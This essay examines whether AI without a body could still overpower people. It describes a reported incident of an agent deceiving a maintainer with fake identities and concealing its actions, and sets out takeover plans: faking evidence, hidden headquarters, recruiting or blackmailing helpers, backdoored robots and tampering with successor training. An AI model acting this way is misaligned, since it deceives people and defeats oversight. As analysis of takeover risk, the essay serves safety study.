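# Physical embodiment and the balance of power between humans and AI: could robots and weapons remove the human advantage?

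## What is the argument that people are safe because AI has no body?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on chips in buildings people own, using electricity people generate, and few of them have limbs, vehicles or weapons. Some writers conclude that humanity could always win a conflict with AI, however clever it became, because people could cut the power or send in soldiers. Others reply that an AI could act through people and computer networks, or that robots, drones and automated armed forces will in time supply the physical means it lacks. The disagreement matters for judging how dangerous a misaligned AI would be, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

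### Basic terms

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that works towards a goal over many steps without asking a person to approve each one. It might search the web, write and run code, send an email, check the result and pick the next step. Agents differ in how much they decide for themselves. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of Waymo's robot taxis in his Understanding AI newsletter article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. The driving software will cross a double yellow line to get round a parked vehicle, but Waymo's staff and simpler programs decide which customers it collects and what they pay.

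In this debate, embodiment means an AI system's ability to sense and act in the physical world through a machine it operates, even if the AI runs somewhere else. Large AI models mostly run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling, and the user's phone or laptop only shows the answer. A robot controller is software, usually on a small computer inside the robot, that turns an instruction such as "lift the box" into motor commands and uses sensor readings to correct the movement as it goes. An AI in a distant data centre has a body for as long as it can send instructions to such a controller.

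There are also three bad outcomes to distinguish. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will, whether or not they kill anyone. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, discusses AI systems taking control over the future from humans. Extinction means that every human dies, which is a much stricter condition.

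Writers on the subject often use terms that cover more than one of these outcomes. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, which includes both takeover and extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. This definition concerns harm and doesn't specify who ends up in charge. The differences matter because an AI's lack of a body may protect people well against one outcome but poorly against another.

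### The argument in numbered steps

In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. AI systems run on hardware, and that hardware stands at known places.
2. People control those places, and they control nearly all organised force.
3. AI systems have no bodies, so they cannot physically resist.
4. Therefore people would win a conflict with AI systems.

The three premises are reasonable as a rough description of the present. The one about known places needs a qualification because, as Vox has pointed out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres at once. People know where the large data centres are, but they wouldn't necessarily know which machines held a copy of a particular program.

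The larger problem is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. People would also have to notice the conflict while they still had the advantage, and agree to act on it. The AI would have to have no way to get what it lacked. And for humanity to *always* be able to win, the premises would have to stay true, but they all describe the present. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a rogue AI with physical aims would need to get either robots or people to do the work. The numbered argument rules out robots for now, but it does not rule out an AI getting people to work for it.

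A separate, philosophical claim is that intelligence itself requires a body. Colarossi, in *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body*, follows the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in arguing that software without a lived body can only simulate intelligence. The argument above instead allows that an AI could have any level of intelligence and denies only that it has the means to act. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, treats intelligence and physical ability separately, and now expects the industry to build real minds eventually but still holds that mastery of the physical world must come through interaction with it.

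### The cat and the emus

The best-known informal version comes from *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes how a machine far cleverer than people might come to rule them. Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking, whom illness had left almost completely paralysed, could model the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but he could do nothing if the cat didn't want to go. Cegłowski argued that an AI would start in the same position, "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

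Cegłowski then replaced Hawking with Albert Einstein, whom he described as burly. Einstein could at least grab the cat, but he would be relying on brute force and the cat might hold its own, so even an AI with a body might struggle to make people obey. He also argued that numbers and technology don't guarantee success. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers took machine guns to the emus that were damaging farmland, and the birds scattered and humiliated them. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still retelling the talk's story of Hawking's cat this June.

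The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the examples one at a time in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). On the cat, it argued that anyone with an internet connection can hire help, so an AI could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to put the cat in a carrier. Given time, conditioning would get the cat in without force. MIRI added that people are easier than cats to influence through a text channel, because they act on speech and abstract ideas and so can be persuaded, hired or blackmailed.

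Cegłowski anticipated part of this. He said that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, there is no guarantee that a machine could think like a human, any more than people can think like a cat. That doubt is fair for a mind built from scratch, but harder to sustain for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing and converse fluently.

The failed campaign against the emus is some evidence that an AI would find it hard to kill everyone, but almost none about whether an AI could take over. Between 2 November and 10 December 1932, soldiers with Lewis guns confirmed 986 kills in the Campion district of Western Australia and made very little difference to the emu population. The emus survived because there were many of them, spread over a large area, and the same is true of people. But the emus only had to stay alive, and doing so gave them no control over Western Australia. The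 government was trying to protect crops in one farming district and could give up without losing much.

People have tended to win longer contests with animals. MIRI gives the examples of rats and mosquitoes. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Engineers can release male mosquitoes carrying a gene that makes them father only sons, until there may be too few females for the species to survive. The dwarf emu of Kangaroo Island is another example. Matthew Flinders recorded it in 1802, when it was reportedly quite common around one bay, and it was extinct by about 1827.

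But MIRI's cases also have a weakness, because the people who poisoned the rats had hands, and so did everyone who built the laboratories where the mosquitoes came from. No animal contest has matched a highly intelligent mind without a body against a weaker mind with one over a long period, so the record can't settle the question either way. A reply in a reader discussion on Understanding AI makes a related point about the European conquest of the Americas, which people often cite as a victory of the more capable side. According to the reply, the Europeans were no cleverer than the people they met, but they had brought cannons and muskets (and diseases). Without their tools, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

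Cegłowski's animal examples show only that a clever party with no tools, no helpers and little time can lose to a stupid one. Whether an AI would be in that position depends on what people withhold from it.

### Force, infrastructure and dependence

People's physical advantage over AI systems has three parts, which the numbered argument does not separate. The first is force, meaning soldiers, police and weapons. The second is infrastructure, meaning the power to cut an AI's electricity or destroy the hardware it runs on. The third is dependence, meaning the AI's need for human labour to keep its machines going. Different developments would remove each part.

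In the same Understanding AI discussion, Lee made the sceptic's case about force by imagining an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asking how it would build an army. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and that the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were building, and somebody would report it. A deserted Pacific island would need a port and an airport before the first factory could be built, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

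This argument is persuasive for an AI that has to build an army from nothing, but an AI that gained command of existing forces would skip all of those steps. Lee conceded it was plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and his remedy was to keep it out of weapons and other key infrastructure. His confidence therefore rests partly on a policy that governments and companies may not follow. People would lose their advantage in force if enough armed machines or human soldiers obeyed an AI.

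Lee also doubts that people would have to face a hostile AI alone. A human player loses to the best chess software, but the match is much fairer if she can use chess software too. In Understanding AI, Lee expects the same if everyone has a powerful AI assistant to help them against a hostile system. That holds only if the assistants stay loyal, and Karnofsky, in his reply to the whole argument, starts from the premise that AI systems coordinate with one another against people.

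People could lose their advantage in infrastructure even without robots. An AI might have copies on so many machines, or on machines whose owners did not know about them, that cutting the power in a few places would achieve little. Hospitals, banks and power grids might also come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody would dare switch it off, even if they could. Losing the advantage in force could also remove the advantage in infrastructure, because people who could no longer get past the guards at a data centre would be unable to shut it down.

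In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his more recent exchange with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, Lee argues that humans have an advantage because AI depends on them. The two disagree about nearly every forecast but mostly agree about the present. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee accepts that. He says that if the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and that people also have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. Robots may do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, he argues, but companies will still hire a person for the rest.

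Cegłowski also made a version of this argument. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. MIRI answered that digital minds can copy themselves, so one rack of servers might hold whole villages of Einsteins sharing every insight. Copying would solve the shortage of brains but not the shortage of factories. A contributor to another discussion on Understanding AI argued that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket far sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI can speed up those steps only so much.

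AI would stop depending on people if enough robots could do all of this work, a condition Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Until then, this dependence gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everybody, but it protects people less against being ruled. Lee concedes that a society is theoretically possible in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and get instructions through earpieces. He thinks this could come a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

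The obvious counter-argument is that factories can supply the missing body. Machines can be stronger than people and react faster. In *Is human control over AI even possible?*, Giesea cites the fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd, who held that the pilot who observes, decides and acts most quickly wins. Giesea asks how people would keep control against systems that process information in milliseconds. Cegłowski says in his own talk that evolution never got past the cheetah, but people built the motorcycle. He was conceding a point about minds, and the comparison applies at least as well to muscles. A soldier takes about eighteen years to grow up and months to train, while a factory can make identical machines for as long as the parts last and copy one machine's training into all the others. If such machines fought for an AI, guarded its data centres and repaired its power lines, people could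 lose all three advantages. The machines would first have to exist in large numbers, keep working without human repair crews, and take orders from the AI instead of the people who bought them.

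## Could an AI without a body still defeat people?

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case that an AI without a body could defeat people. In Cold Takes, he asked readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down human civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thought this population would be worth worrying about, and that AI systems without bodies are worth worrying about for the same reason. In this argument, he considered only whether an attack could succeed, leaving aside why AI systems would want to attack.

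Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. The danger comes from the number of copies. Earlier writers such as Bostrom had mostly imagined an AI far cleverer than any person, able to invent new kinds of weapons or talk anyone into anything. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said the whole case for extreme concern would hold even if AI never became smarter than a human.

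### From one system to hundreds of millions

Producing an AI model, which engineers call training, takes far more computing than running the finished model for a while. Whoever trains the first human-level system will still have the computers afterwards and can use them to run copies. Karnofsky counted the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP every second. The rest is division:

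- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time
- 10^16 seconds ÷ about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year ≈ 317 million years

That is one copy for 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year. The number that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took the developer's computers a year, they could then run about 317 million copies at once. If they did the same training in four months, they could run three times as many.

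Karnofsky rounded the figure to 300 million and noted that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces. The world has roughly 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would add about 6 per cent; Karnofsky's range was 5 to 10 per cent. The military comparison is easy to misread, because the copies could do office work but could not physically fight.

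Both inputs were guesses. Karnofsky took them from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had tried to estimate how much computing a human-level system would need, and he chose values that fitted such a system arriving around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing in her central estimate, and that training would take about ten times the computing she expected to be available in 2036. He noted that her central assumptions, with a later date and a larger training run, would give an even bigger population. But the population is the ratio of the two inputs, and if he had kept his training figure and used Cotra's central estimate for running a copy, the result would have been 32 million copies. That is well under 1 per cent of the working-age population, but still more than ten times the size of the American armed forces.

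Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave the figure as over 30,000 for the whole company.) Karnofsky's hypothetical population is roughly ten thousand times larger. Raj's figure leaves out any agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms, everything its customers run and every other company's systems. It also counts only the agents Anthropic chose to run, which may be far fewer than its hardware could support. These agents are also not the human-level workers in Karnofsky's argument. According to Raj, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, and did not work fully autonomously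 in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

Even at this scale, people can't watch the agents directly. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person.

### Money, property and only then force

Karnofsky expected each copy to have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies on them. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same machines. He thought they might end up with an economy of their own at least as large as the human one.

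This inference is probably too hasty. Traders and software engineers are highly paid partly because there are few of them, and adding 300 million more would lower what each could earn. But the AI systems would not need to earn as much as today's traders, only enough to pay for property, which is the next step.

Karnofsky accepted that they would be vulnerable at first. If people realised what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers stood. So the AI systems would need what he called an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and build equipment without anyone being able to stop them. He described several ways to get one:

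- A human ally could rent the land and the servers. On paper the site would belong to a person, so the authorities would find it hard to spot.
- The AI systems could exploit security holes in their own company's computers and fake the evidence of what they were doing. They would seem to be hard at work for the company while they used its servers for themselves.
- If they already operated large numbers of military drones, they could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government that would protect them.

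From there they could buy more property, build factories and perhaps get unwitting manufacturers to produce robots with a backdoor for the AI. Once the site had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now. The AI systems could also spread over several sites, some underground. They would have enough force to defeat everybody else only at the end of this process.

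Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the problem and might make it worse. If people ran only a few human-level systems, most of the world's computers would be free for the first one that escaped. That system could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and start earning money. Because servers can be rented remotely, it might look like any other finance firm. The break-in is the least speculative part of this scenario, since OpenAI's models have already hacked the startup Hugging Face, as Ghaffary noted.

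But a headquarters is a physical place, and until robots can build and maintain it, the whole plan depends on people.

### Getting people to act as hands

Many of these people wouldn't need to know whom they were working for. A firm with only a website, a bank account and a lease can hire electricians and guards for ordinary paid work. If the firm seems like a plausible customer, they have little reason to ask whether a human is behind the emails. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky pointed out that an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. MIRI made the same point when it suggested hiring someone on TaskRabbit to catch the cat.

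That is no longer enough when the work looks criminal or the police come asking questions. The AI then needs people who will knowingly take its side. Karnofsky's list of methods includes deception, blackmail and sincere promises that helpers will do well once AI systems are in charge. Such a promise could be credible, because, as he told Wiblin and Harris, leaving humans a good life on Earth might take only a tiny share of a victorious AI's resources.

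The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

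The human persuaders were skilled. Some were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat.

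| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 13 |

The AI won by writing more and replying faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. This advantage probably shrinks in a phone call, because nobody can speak 300 words in a second.

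The fourth experiment tested what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants got another chance to donate after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation made no measurable difference.

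Giving away some of a pound you have just received is cheap, legal and socially approved. Hiding servers for an AI is none of those, and the helper would have to stay loyal for months or years. So the experiments show that AI persuades by text better than people do, but not that it can recruit accomplices.

An AI recruiting helpers needs to persuade only a few people out of a great many, though, not the average person. But each approach risks exposure. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help and one in 1,000 would report the request. To find 100 helpers, the AI would have to approach a million people, and about 1,000 of them would report it. It could do better by choosing its targets, or by waiting until a person trusted it before asking for anything suspicious.

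Karnofsky takes a similar view. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he called persuading strangers an overrated risk. He argued that a million extra persuaders would achieve little, as political campaigns have found after spending fortunes trying to change votes, whereas a million extra scientists would greatly speed up a science. He added that large effects in studies tend to be on topics people have hardly thought about, and that behaviour is much harder to change. The later donation experiment is some evidence against that last point, but only for sums measured in pence.

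He was more worried about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. If 1 or 10 per cent of the population were completely loyal to such a companion, he said, people would be in a much worse position to stay in charge. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this, because they paired strangers for one or a few conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

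### The maintainer who refused

An AI agent has already tried to manipulate a real person into helping it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anybody can propose changes and a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who also suspected the code opened it safely in an isolated environment.

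Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Deceiving a person was one way it found to finish its exercise. But AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and could not say whether the agent understood that the people were real.

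The refusal is encouraging, although AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The circumstances also favoured refusal, because checking suspicious code is part of a maintainer's job. The agent needed approval for one particular project, whereas an AI looking for a warehouse can try another landlord if one refuses.

Helpers who agree may be a bigger problem for the AI than people who refuse, because they can reveal the secret. If 100 people knew it and each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 per cent. This risk limits how many people could knowingly work for a hidden headquarters, but it doesn't apply to workers who don't know the secret.

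In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that an AI could get around the problem by having allies who don't need to keep a secret. It could make friends with large numbers of people and complain to them, perhaps honestly, that AI systems have no privacy or property. Those friends could become a political movement that objected whenever a company tried to restrain the AI. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that companies would train their models not to say such things. Karnofsky thought this might only teach the models to stay quiet until they had many friends, and that many of the models might then speak out at once.

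### Would the copies cooperate, and would governments wait?

Karnofsky's 2022 argument assumes that AI systems act together. When he considered the objection that rival companies' systems would keep one another in check, he answered that this would not help if they all sided against people. That is true, but it repeats the assumption. He added in Cold Takes that the systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. Email would let them communicate, but they would still have to decide whether to trust each other. Models from different companies have less in common than two copies of one model, which may have very similar tendencies. Yet even the copies might have different instructions and jobs, such as trading currencies and guarding a bank's network, and neither could easily check another system's claim to be a copy.

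In the AISI tests, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. This is a little evidence that separate agents can find each other and share resources without anyone building them a channel. But these agents all had the same assignment, and cooperation is much easier between agents with the same goal.

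By 2025 Karnofsky himself named coordination as a likely obstacle, especially between AI systems at different companies. Wiblin added that a model waiting for a good time to act may be replaced by a newer one with different goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give an AI a deadline, and thought it might respond by secretly interfering with its successors' training to make them more like itself. To do that well, the AI would have to solve part of its developers' own problem of giving a new system the goals they intend.

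Most of the 2022 story also leaves out governments. In it, one company runs hundreds of millions of AI workers and has time to put them to use. A state that saw a rival about to gain so much scientific and military labour would have strong reasons to steal the system, sabotage it or bomb the data centre. Any of these could interrupt the AIs while they were slowly acquiring money, then property, then weapons.

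Rivalry could help the AI too. A government that treated the AI as a strategic asset might put it in a hardened site with its own power supply, armed guards and strict secrecy. That would give the AI most of what it needs from a headquarters without recruiting anybody. Officials would also be reluctant to switch it off over an ambiguous warning sign if they believed a rival was close behind.

### Easy or hard?

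Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, later gave an answer that depends on how capable the AI systems are. He told 80,000 Hours that people would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if the systems were far more capable than humans. But he thought people might be able to make takeover very hard or basically impossible while the systems are only at about human level.

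Karnofsky reasoned from past conflicts that the side that starts with more resources tends to win, as does the side defending its own ground. People would have both advantages over AI systems, and he thought better technology was the most likely way to overcome them. In 2022 he put most weight on the size of the AI population, but in 2025 he shifted it to research. He said that if AI systems can't match a good human research team even with plenty of resources and help, it is very hard to imagine them taking over the world. In July 2025 he believed they still couldn't match one. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent suggests that this was changing a year later, at least in AI research, though humans still supervised that work. Karnofsky knew of nobody running a comparable daily test of AI research in robotics.

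In Karnofsky's 2022 story, AI systems mostly behaved themselves while their numbers and power grew. In the 2025 interview he suggested that an AI's best plan might be to wait, being helpful and honest, while people handed over more and more of the economy. He thought a biological weapon would be one of the worst choices, because it would alarm everyone without putting the AI in charge of anything. For most of this period, an AI that waited would not need secret accomplices or a rented warehouse. Its customers would build the data centres and keep them running because the AI was useful to them.

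An AI without a body can resist physically through people who work for it, believe in it or depend on it, whether or not they know what they are protecting. This is a strong answer to one premise of the no-body argument, that AI systems cannot physically resist because they have no bodies. It does not refute the premise that people control nearly all organised force. Hired electricians can keep a server running, but they can't hold a building against soldiers, and nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to getting an army to change sides. To overcome the human advantage in force, the AI systems Karnofsky describes have to build weapons, take over existing ones or make governments afraid to attack.

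## How much physical force would a takeover need?

How much force an AI would need depends on its goal. To kill everyone, it would have to reach people on remote islands and in mountain villages. To rule, it would have to make enough people obey and keep them obeying, but it might hardly have to fight if governments gave in to a threat. A person's "p(doom)", the AI industry's shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, is too vague to help here because some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

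### Killing everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined human extinction, the most demanding outcome. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

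The team took three hazards commonly seen as threats to humanity (nuclear war, pandemics and climate change) and assessed whether an AI could use each of them to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to. They also did not count scenarios in which society collapsed and most but not all people died.

Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold a total of more than 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer thought that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

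The team was less sure about pandemics. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious in the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), where the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would also isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

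The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, even if an AI made it worse, because people would move to wherever they could still live. They accepted that deliberate, industrial-scale interference with the climate was a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, although they could not see clearly what AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but his original hypothesis did not fully hold. The team also acknowledged that several hazards together might cause extinction even if none could alone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

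From the three cases, they drew up a list of four things an AI would need:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction. None of the scenarios could happen by accident.
2. It would need control of key cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machinery that computers operate.
3. It would need to keep running without human maintainers.
4. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.

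Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Only the third clearly requires robots. An AI might gain control of machinery through a network, and the team expected that an AI interfering with nuclear weapons would do so through computer systems. An AI could also persuade people without having a body. But a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would also kill the people who keep the power on, and the AI would still have to deal with the surviving isolated communities. The team thought an AI could act physically only with human helpers or generally capable robots. Very few people would knowingly help hunt down the last humans, so the AI would need robots for the final stage.

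A takeover has fewer requirements than extinction. An AI that rules a living population doesn't need to aim for extinction, and it has plenty of people to maintain its machines. It would still need to control some important machinery and get people's help, but it might be able to do both without a body. So the RAND study is much better evidence that people would survive a conflict than that they would win it.

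### Making resistance seem pointless

The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that those who seize power seldom kill all the people they want to rule. In 1940, for example, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. The Observatory treated the ratio of these numbers, about 0.01 per cent, as the share of a population that had to die for the country to lose control. It added that an AI already in charge could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time.

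The calculation leaves out the German army, which had invaded four days before the bombing and was already fighting in Rotterdam. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign, and including them roughly triples the percentage, though it remains tiny. The army's ability to take the next city whether or not it surrendered mattered more. The bombing persuaded the Dutch commanders that fighting on would kill many people without changing the outcome, but only because an army was ready to occupy the country.

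Britain's experience over the following months shows how much this mattered. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians there between September 1940 and May 1941, or roughly 0.08 per cent of a population of about 48 million. That share is more than six times the Observatory's figure for the Netherlands. The German army could not cross the Channel, and Britain did not surrender.

A government can surrender before an occupying army arrives. Japan surrendered in August 1945, before any Allied soldiers had invaded its main islands. But by then bombing had burned down many of its cities, its navy was almost entirely destroyed, and the Allies were preparing an invasion, so the Japanese government had good reason to think that soldiers would come if it refused.

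An AI that relied on threats would have other problems. The Dutch government escaped to London and continued the war from there, and the world today has nearly 200 governments. If one gave in to an AI, the others could still attack its data centres. People also surrender because they expect to live. An AI that meant to kill everyone later would have to hide that intention, or its subjects would have nothing to lose by fighting. And while it still needed human labour, it could not credibly threaten to kill everybody. It could threaten a city or a power grid, which might make one government hesitate.

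A commenter on the Observatory's article complained that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but not of the policy advice Vermeer drew from it. He argued that people should not halt AI development and give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain extinction. His argument leaves out the possibility of a takeover that left people alive, which would be a further reason for caution.

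The Observatory is also right that gaining control first would change the problem, because an AI in power could acquire whatever it lacked from RAND's list, for example by ordering people to build the robots that would later replace them. But the Rotterdam example doesn't show that an AI could gain control with a threat alone.

### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used cases of small forces defeating much larger ones to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming power at the start. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and he and his allies took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand soldiers,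 took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

Kokotajlo argues that better weapons don't fully explain the conquistadors' victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He thinks the invaders also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, probably because the Spanish and Portuguese had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before. Pizarro, for instance, approached the Inca emperor with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. For months afterwards, Pizarro used the emperor's authority to give orders to the emperor's subjects.

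In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk he gave later that year, Kokotajlo turned this into a general model. He described military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror beats one rival, gains allies and uses them against the next. He also has to become a Schelling point, the choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to settle on it. Each person obeys him partly because the neighbours seem likely to obey too. On this model, an AI that starts with very little needs only enough strength to win the first contest and attract support for the second, even if the rest of the world combined is stronger.

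One serious objection is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett pointed out that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro. It killed their emperor, his successor and most of the other leaders, and those deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Within a few years, smallpox had killed 60 to 90 per cent of the population. Barnett added that Europeans did not manage to conquer most African societies until the late nineteenth century, and that Africans, unlike the Aztecs and Incas, had immunity to these diseases.

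Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. He argued that neither plague nor civil war had helped Afonso, and that even an empire that had lost 90 per cent of its people would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish.

The second of these arguments is weak. A state that loses nine tenths of its people, including many of its commanders, probably loses far more than nine tenths of its ability to fight. The order of events in Mexico also gives Barnett some support. Cortés first ruled the capital through its captive emperor, but the inhabitants drove him out in the summer of 1520. Smallpox then spread through the region, and he took the city the following year. But he also gathered a huge number of allies between his expulsion and his return, so we can't tell from the order of events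 whether smallpox or the allies made the difference.

Afonso supports Kokotajlo's argument better, but only for a more limited kind of conquest. He wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. His success suggests that a small force with good ships and local help can seize valuable sites and defend them against richer opponents. That is closer to holding the protected headquarters in Karnofsky's story than to ruling the world.

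The three cases are also not independent, because Pizarro had probably learned from Cortés. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He admitted he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world.

### Who did the fighting?

At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Around 99 per cent of his army was therefore local (Kokotajlo put it at 98 per cent). Many of the native warriors resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. The conquest is better described as a large rebellion led by a small Spanish force.

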